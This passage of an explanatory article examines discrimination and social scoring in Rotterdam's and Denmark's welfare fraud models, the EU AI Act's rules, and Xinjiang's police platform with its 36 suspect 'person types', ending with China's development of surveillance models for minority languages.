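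This answer conflicts with an interview in which officials said they try to keep the true positive rate, the share of actual fraud and error cases that a model finds, roughly equal across demographic groups. Comparing this rate between groups requires knowing who belongs to each group and checking some people whom the model did not flag. Equal rates would also prove little about wrongful suspicion, as the invented message filter for two languages showed.

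UDK does not appear to have announced any change to the two models since Amnesty's report. Meanwhile, Denmark is preparing to use more AI in public administration. Computerworld's *Ekspert* (2026) reports on a draft law from September that would make it easier for authorities to use AI on citizens' data and to support casework. Critics say the draft does not explain clearly enough how people will stay in control. In October, a leader of the Danish social workers' association warned about the arrival of AI in municipal casework, according to Computerworld's *AI buldrer ind i den kommunale sagsbehandling* (2026). Neither article concerns UDK's fraud models.

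### If the traits really do predict errors

A welfare office could defend such models by saying that some groups do make more errors in their claims. This is quite likely true of people who read little Dutch, because the rules are complicated and the forms are in Dutch. Rotterdam's "fraud" label included honest mistakes, and a person who can't read a letter about reporting a change of address is more likely to miss the deadline.

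But if that is why language predicts errors, it is a poor reason to send a fraud investigator. Rotterdam told the reporters that it wanted to discover changes quickly so that people would not be overpaid or underpaid for long. A translated letter or an appointment with an interpreter would serve that aim better than a search of someone's laundry. Labelling mistakes and deception separately would let the city predict each one and respond differently.

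Rotterdam had much of the data needed to test the defence, because it investigated some claimants at random. For each of those people, an auditor would need the investigation result, the model's score and the person's language skills. The auditor could then check whether people with weak Dutch really had more errors and whether the same score meant the same risk in both groups. The auditor could also run the model without its language inputs to see whether they improved its accuracy. If they did not, the city would have no reason to keep them.

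Favourable results would still leave a choice about fairness. In this invented example, people with weak Dutch do make more errors, and the model is equally good at finding them in both groups:

| | Weak Dutch | Fluent Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims with an error | 300 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 120 | 80 |
| Correct claims, wrongly flagged | 120 | 80 |
| Share of errors found | 40% | 40% |
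| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 50% |
| Share of people with correct claims who face investigation | 17% | 10% |

An investigator would find the flags equally reliable for both groups, but a claimant who has done everything right is 1.7 times as likely to be investigated if her Dutch is weak. As long as error rates differ and the model makes mistakes, no threshold can make all three percentages equal for both groups. Somebody has to decide which percentage matters most, and a city that keeps no figures by group makes that decision without realizing it.

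Under the EU's Race Equality Directive, a neutral-looking practice that puts an ethnic group at a disadvantage is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Preventing wrong payments is a legitimate aim, but a model that does little better than chance would be hard to justify as an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

### The EU's ban on social scoring

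The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, bans some uses of AI, including social scoring. The ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025. It covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to their behaviour, or that occurs in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

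Amnesty believes that UDK's models meet this description because they rate how trustworthy people are, and UDK reruns them every month. The models also use data, such as travel and marital status, that other departments collected for other purposes, and people who are flagged face an intrusive investigation. UDK replied that its controls are not social scoring because they have a clearly defined purpose, are proportionate and aim to ensure correct payments, but it gave Amnesty no evidence that they are proportionate. Amnesty wanted the European Commission's guidelines on the ban, which were still in preparation, to state that discriminatory risk scores are illegal.

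Judged by its wording alone, the Act does not ban all fraud scoring, but it could ban a particular model. Checking a benefit that depends on where someone lives is hardly an unrelated purpose for the address register. Using a stay abroad or a bank account to decide whom to suspect is more open to dispute. Whether the treatment is justified depends on the model's accuracy and on what happens to the people it flags. Asking someone whose records conflict for a copy of their lease is a small burden, but a home visit prompted partly by poor Dutch would be much harder to defend. UDK has not released the figures that would help to decide whether its treatment of claimants is justified.

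A model that is not banned may still count as high-risk. That category includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Amnesty notes that the text does not specifically mention fraud detection, so whether the category covers it is somewhat open to argument. The developers of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works and train it on sufficiently representative data. Rotterdam's training data, with its 52 young people, would have been hard to reconcile with that last duty. Authorities must arrange human oversight of the system, register it in an EU database and assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it, although the Act does not explicitly oblige them to stop if the assessment turns out badly.

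These duties do not apply yet. In the summer of 2026, the EU amended the Act and postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The duties stayed the same. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the rules for high-risk systems too demanding, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU only gave itself more time. The rules may apply to UDK's existing models even later. Amnesty, writing before the amendment, gave the date as 2 August 2030.

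The category therefore matters now, because a model that counts as social scoring is already illegal, while a high-risk one can run for at least another year without meeting the new duties. Until then, claimants have to rely on older laws on discrimination and data protection. The Danish data protection authority told Amnesty that it can step in only after an inquiry or a complaint. Few people would know to complain, because Copenhagen's standard letter to those under investigation says that a "registry comparison" selected them and does not mention an algorithm.

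## The list of suspicious behaviours in Xinjiang's police system

The welfare programs in Rotterdam and Denmark used data to determine which claimants looked risky or unusual. In Xinjiang, a region of north-west China, officials listed in advance the kinds of people to treat as suspicious, and police software applied the list to the whole population. Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language, make up about 45% of the region's 26 million inhabitants, and Han Chinese about 42%.

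The software, called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, combines records about residents from many sources and sends alerts to police and other officials. In March 2016 its builder, the state-owned military contractor CETC, announced a government contract for a program that would flag unusual behaviour to predict terrorism. From late 2016 the authorities detained Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in what they call "political education" camps. By credible estimates, the camps held up to one million people.

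### Taking the app apart

Most of what outsiders know about the platform comes from Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression*, a May 2019 analysis of the phone app through which officials used it. The group found the app in early 2018, when anyone could download it. Maya Wang, who led the research, explains in *China’s ‘Big Brother’ App* (2019) how they checked that it was real. The app's digital certificate, which serves as its developer's signature, matched that of another app on a Chinese government website. The developer was a CETC subsidiary. A person who knew the real app also recognised the screens.

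Cure53, a security company in Berlin, then reverse-engineered a version of the app from November 2017. The team had no password and chose not to connect to the platform's servers. It rebuilt some of the app's screens, without residents' data, and read the source code behind many others. Some phrases made no sense without local knowledge. An informant in Xinjiang explained, for example, that "followers of Six Lines" meant followers of certain religious scholars whom the authorities consider threatening.

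Examining an app's code can show what a developer put into it, but not that anyone used it. This weakness led Human Rights Watch to make a correction. It first reported that the app used facial recognition from the Chinese company Face++. After the company objected, Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Face++ code in the app did not work.

### From an alert to an arrest

The app had fields for a resident's height, blood type, car, bank account, relatives, religion and politics. Officials filled these in on the street, in the camps and during home visits, which some 200,000 of them had been making since 2014. The central system also received data from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters and parcel deliveries. Some checkpoints secretly recorded identifying numbers from the phones of people walking through.

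When a record looked irregular, the platform sent an official an "investigative mission". If a household used an unusual amount of electricity, for instance, the official received the meter reading and the dates, and had to find out why. The menu of answers included new appliances, renovation, being a farmer, having tools with "no reasonable domestic use", and giving no explanation. The official then decided whether the police should investigate further.

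A similar alert went out when the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, or when the platform lost track of a phone. Other alerts concerned relatives. The code lists people as "problematic" if they were related to someone who had a new phone number, or who had left the country three days earlier.

The code contains three possible instructions for people the system flagged at checkpoints: collect information, hold them for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. The platform also produced lists of people for officials to consider detaining. The app scored officials on how they completed their tasks, which gave them a reason to keep up with the alerts.

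### The 36 types of people

One page of the app had a menu of 36 "person types" for special attention, which Human Rights Watch translated in full. The types fall into the following groups.

| Group | Types | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Religious practice | 5 | Unofficial imams, people who went on Hajj without state permission |
| Earlier punishment or police attention, sometimes a relative's | 6 | People who have been through political education, families of people released after the 2009 riots |
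| Travel and moving house | 8 | People back from abroad, people who suddenly sell everything and move |
| Life at home | 9 | People who use a lot of electricity, people with more children than allowed |
| Mismatched records | 3 | People who use a phone registered to someone else |
| Links to other people or cases | 4 | People linked to someone abroad |
| Other | 1 | |

A few of these types are obviously connected with violence, such as relatives of people who blew themselves up, but most describe ordinary life. One type covers people who know welding and how to make explosives, which groups a common trade with a dangerous skill.

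The app includes no reasons for the types, but some appear in regional law. A 2017 Xinjiang regulation lists 15 "primary expressions" of extremism, including refusing public goods and services such as radio and television, and undermining family planning policy, according to the UN human rights office's assessment of the region, OHCHR (2022). The last three norms in the table come from official policy, while the first four are inferences from the app's forms and from how the authorities treat phones and religion.

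| Type | What it may describe | Norm that makes it suspect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does not socialise with neighbours and seldom uses the front door | Shyness, illness, a quarrel, a handier back door | Neighbours and officials should be able to see how people live |
| Uses an abnormal amount of electricity | A new heater, building work, farm equipment | Consumption should stay near an expected level |
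| Has given up a smartphone | Saving money, a broken phone, a wish for privacy | Police should be able to trace and search people's phones |
| Collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm" | Charity | Religious commitment should be limited and under state control |
| Went on Hajj without permission | A pilgrimage that Islam makes a duty | Only the state may organise the pilgrimage |
| Has more children than allowed | A large family | Family planning limits, which the regulation links to extremism |
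| Is unwilling to "enjoy policies that benefit the people" | Independence, distrust, lack of interest | People should accept what the state provides, as the regulation requires |

"With enthusiasm" is a judgement, though it sounds like a description. Two men could collect the same sum for the same roof, and the visiting official's opinion of each man's manner would determine whether he matched the type.

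Residents could not avoid the list by following the rules. They could match a type by registering with the authorities to travel abroad or by failing to mention a passport. Moving into or out of an area also counted. The app treated 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious, but giving up a smartphone to be safe was suspicious too. One type applied to people whose electricity meter number was missing from the data officials had collected, so an official's oversight could count against the household. Another applied to anyone who had been through political education, which made a past detention grounds for further attention.

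### Written rules and learned patterns

Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform seems to work through simple conditional statements:

if the driver is not the car's registered owner, then investigate the driver

Rotterdam's model learned to penalise poor Dutch from old investigations, and reporters had to run tests to discover this. In Xinjiang, somebody typed the rule about the front door into a menu, so biased training data can't explain it and no statistical test is needed to find it. Whoever wrote the rule could also remove it by deleting a line, which was not possible with the bias in Rotterdam's model.

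Residents could not read these written rules. If they could, the rules should have been easier to challenge, because anyone could have objected to a particular one. A man who had left Urumqi, the regional capital, told Human Rights Watch that people didn't know whether the apps and web pages on their phones counted as unlawful. Residents also have no formal way to find out what the platform holds about them.

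The contrast with learned patterns has limits. To call a household's electricity use "abnormal", the system must compare it with some normal level, as Denmark's model did with households, and that level cannot be determined from the code. Human Rights Watch examined only the app, so it could not tell whether the central system also used statistical methods.

Rules this broad would flag mostly harmless people even if they worked as intended. The government says it arrested 12,995 terrorists in Xinjiang between 2014 and early 2019. Suppose one rule flagged 2% of the region's 13 million Turkic Muslims, or 260,000 people, including all 12,995 of those arrested. Then 95% of those flagged would still be people the government did not count as terrorists. The 2% is hypothetical, but a rule about moving house or returning from abroad could easily flag more people than that.

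### What the code proves and what later evidence adds

The code proves that officials had these categories, forms and instructions, but not how often they used each one or what happened to the people who matched. Human Rights Watch relied on interviews with former residents, whose names it changed, for evidence of both.

Amnesty International's *The omnipresent surveillance state* draws on interviews with 65 members of ethnic minorities who lived in Xinjiang between 2017 and 2021, all of whom described living under surveillance. A man said that a week after his release from police detention, an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Police took him to a station and advised him to avoid public places. A woman living abroad said that police found WhatsApp on her husband's phone and wanted a receipt showing that the phone came with it installed. She sent one, but the authorities took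 him to a camp soon afterwards. These accounts closely match the app's forms, but a person at a checkpoint hears only the alarm and can't know which rule set it off.

The Aksu List connects the platform to individual detentions. It is a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 people from Aksu, a prefecture in western Xinjiang. An anonymous source passed it to the broadcaster Radio Free Asia in late 2018. For each person, it gives the date of detention, the reason for it, and why the platform had flagged them. Human Rights Watch's *Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020) describes how the group checked the list's authenticity. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on it. Of 27 Chinese mobile numbers, 14 led to accounts on the messaging service WeChat, most of which seemed to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. A search for court records of 20 listed crimes found nothing, although the public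 database is far from complete.

The platform flagged a woman the group calls Ms. T for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. Of the two foreign numbers on the list, only this one still worked, and her sister answered it.

Many of the recorded reasons match the 36 types, including unofficial pilgrimages, having too many children, using other people's phones and periods out of contact. Others go beyond these types. One man had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and let his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. One woman had visited the city of Kashgar once and stayed overnight in Hotan once, both in 2013. Officials called some people untrustworthy because they were born after 1980.

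The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detentions. About four in five of these detainees were on the list because of a relative. About one in five, or roughly 2% of the whole list, had allegedly downloaded or shared forbidden material themselves. No entry in this group accused anyone of committing, plotting or supporting violence.

The list of detainees also suggests that officials did not apply the rules equally. Most of the 36 types mention neither religion nor ethnicity, and the platform collected data on everyone. Yet Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on the list is Uyghur. The list seems to come from an area where Uyghurs are 80% of the population, so detentions unrelated to ethnicity would have included about 400 people from other groups. Unless somebody compiled a list of Uyghurs only, the inequality must have arisen in matching people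 to the types or in the officials' decisions about whom to detain.

Those decisions did not always depend on the software. An official who had worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that "there were quotas for arrests in all the locales", and that he and his colleagues began arresting people at random, including drunkards and people they considered lazy. Later, he said, they grew tired of the work, so they asked leading questions and ticked the harmless answer. The earliest detentions on the Aksu List date from mid-2016, months before the first version of the app. The platform supplied names and reasons, but the quotas may explain the number of detentions better than any rule.

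Other leaks broadly support this account. The Karakax List, from about June 2019, contains repeated references to the platform in assessments of whether to keep people detained. The Intercept obtained a large police database centred on Urumqi, whose reports add detail about surveillance and internment there. According to government reports from 2018 and 2019, officials also used the platform's data to screen applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes. In one county they used it to choose politically reliable people for work in distant factories, under conditions that Human Rights Watch describes as often coercive.

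### The government's account and the UN's assessment

The Chinese government presents its measures in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism. It began a campaign against terrorism there in May 2014, after riots in Urumqi in 2009 and a series of attacks in Xinjiang and elsewhere in China. Bombers struck a market in Urumqi that month, and some Uyghurs joined armed groups in Syria and Afghanistan. In a 2019 policy paper, the government said it had broken up 1,588 violent gangs and seized 2,052 explosive devices since 2014. It also says that no terrorist incident has occurred in the region since 2016. Officials have described their systems as targeting criminals "with precision".

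The government first denied the camps existed. In October 2018 the region's chairman said they protected the country from terrorism and gave Uyghurs vocational training, as Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group Details How China Uses a Mobile App* recounts. CETC and the app's developer did not answer Human Rights Watch's letter.

The threat was real, although outsiders can't verify most of the government's figures because it controls access to the region. Even if attacks stopped, that would not show that watching front doors was the reason, since the authorities introduced checkpoints, mass detention and many other controls in the same years. The policy paper also reports that the authorities punished 30,645 people for illegal religious activities, more than twice the number it calls terrorists, which is hard to reconcile with a campaign aimed precisely at violence.

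OHCHR traces much of the problem to the law. Chinese law defines terrorism to include "propositions" that create "social panic", without explaining either term. UN documents refer to *violent* extremism, but Chinese law and policy refer to extremism alone, which lets officials treat a personal religious choice as a security matter. Officials used lists of signs before the app. Since December 2014, local authorities had reportedly been distributing a list of 75 signs of religious extremism, including young men with big beards and people who suddenly stop drinking and smoking. OHCHR thinks the 2017 regulation may have been an attempt to standardise such lists. The software therefore seems to have automated judgements that officials were already making from paper lists.

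OHCHR's assessment, published on 31 August 2022, found severe and undue restrictions on a wide range of rights, with a "discriminatory component" against Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups. According to ISHR's *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*, it concluded that these restrictions "may constitute international crimes, including crimes against humanity". China rejected the assessment, and OHCHR published the government's reply as an annex.

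### The platform since 2020

Nobody outside the Chinese government seems to have published evidence on how the platform works in 2025 or 2026, or on whether police still use the 36 types. In January 2020, CETC won a contract worth about $43 million to build a system of the same name in Yinchuan. That city is the capital of Ningxia, the region with the highest concentration of Hui, another Muslim minority. It is unclear how officials there use the system.

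Surveillance in Xinjiang does not appear to have eased. An interviewee in Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026) said it is so pervasive that individual precautions give activists there little protection. The newest evidence concerns what people write and say, and comes mainly from *The Party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank.

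### Language models for Uyghur and Tibetan

Chinese censors already use language models to filter posts, but those models work in Chinese. Commercial models, including DeepSeek's, handle the country's minority languages poorly because the market is small. China has about 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans, 6 million Mongols and 1.7 million Koreans. Not all of them use their group's language, but millions post in languages that the filters can't process.

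The state is paying to close this gap. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. One of its main research areas is public opinion among minorities. Its researchers collect and classify the text, pictures, emoticons and videos that users post, and aim to build a platform for "public-opinion prevention and control" that would detect topics, track sentiment and give early warnings. On its website, the laboratory justifies this work by citing the danger that people with "ulterior motives" will spread false information and damage ethnic unity.

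In June 2025, authorities in Lhasa, Tibet's capital, announced a project to promote Tibetan models, partly for the city's "long-term stability". A Tibetan model followed in November, pending registration with the regulator, according to Tibetan Review's *China developing AI surveillance systems in minority languages* (2025).

The laboratory also intends to monitor speech in countries along the Belt and Road, China's programme of trade and infrastructure abroad, and describes the same technology for both purposes. Many people across the border speak Kazakh or Mongolian, and more than a million people in Central Asia and Turkey speak Uyghur. Uyghurs who have left China could therefore still be monitored.

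ASPI relies largely on the institutions' own descriptions of their goals and acknowledges that its evidence is partial. Those descriptions show what the state wants and funds, but not that a finished platform is scanning Uyghur messages or that police act on its results. Some of the work also has harmless uses. In 2025 DeepSeek launched a government service for the border city of Khorgos that can answer residents in Uyghur and Kazakh as well as Chinese and Russian.

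If the monitoring platform works as described, its model will learn from examples what counts as sensitive, unlike the menu of 36 types. People won't have to write rules for particular phrases, or be able to find such rules later by reading the code. The examples are likely to be scarce and one-sided, because state media supply a substantial share of web text in Uyghur. The people who label them may also misread posts, as BSR suspected Meta's reviewers had done with Palestinian Arabic. Weak language software may have spared Uyghur and Tibetan speakers such mistakes until now. The laboratory does not appear to have published error rates for any of these languages, and a Uyghur speaker in Xinjiang who reported a mistaken flag would draw police attention.
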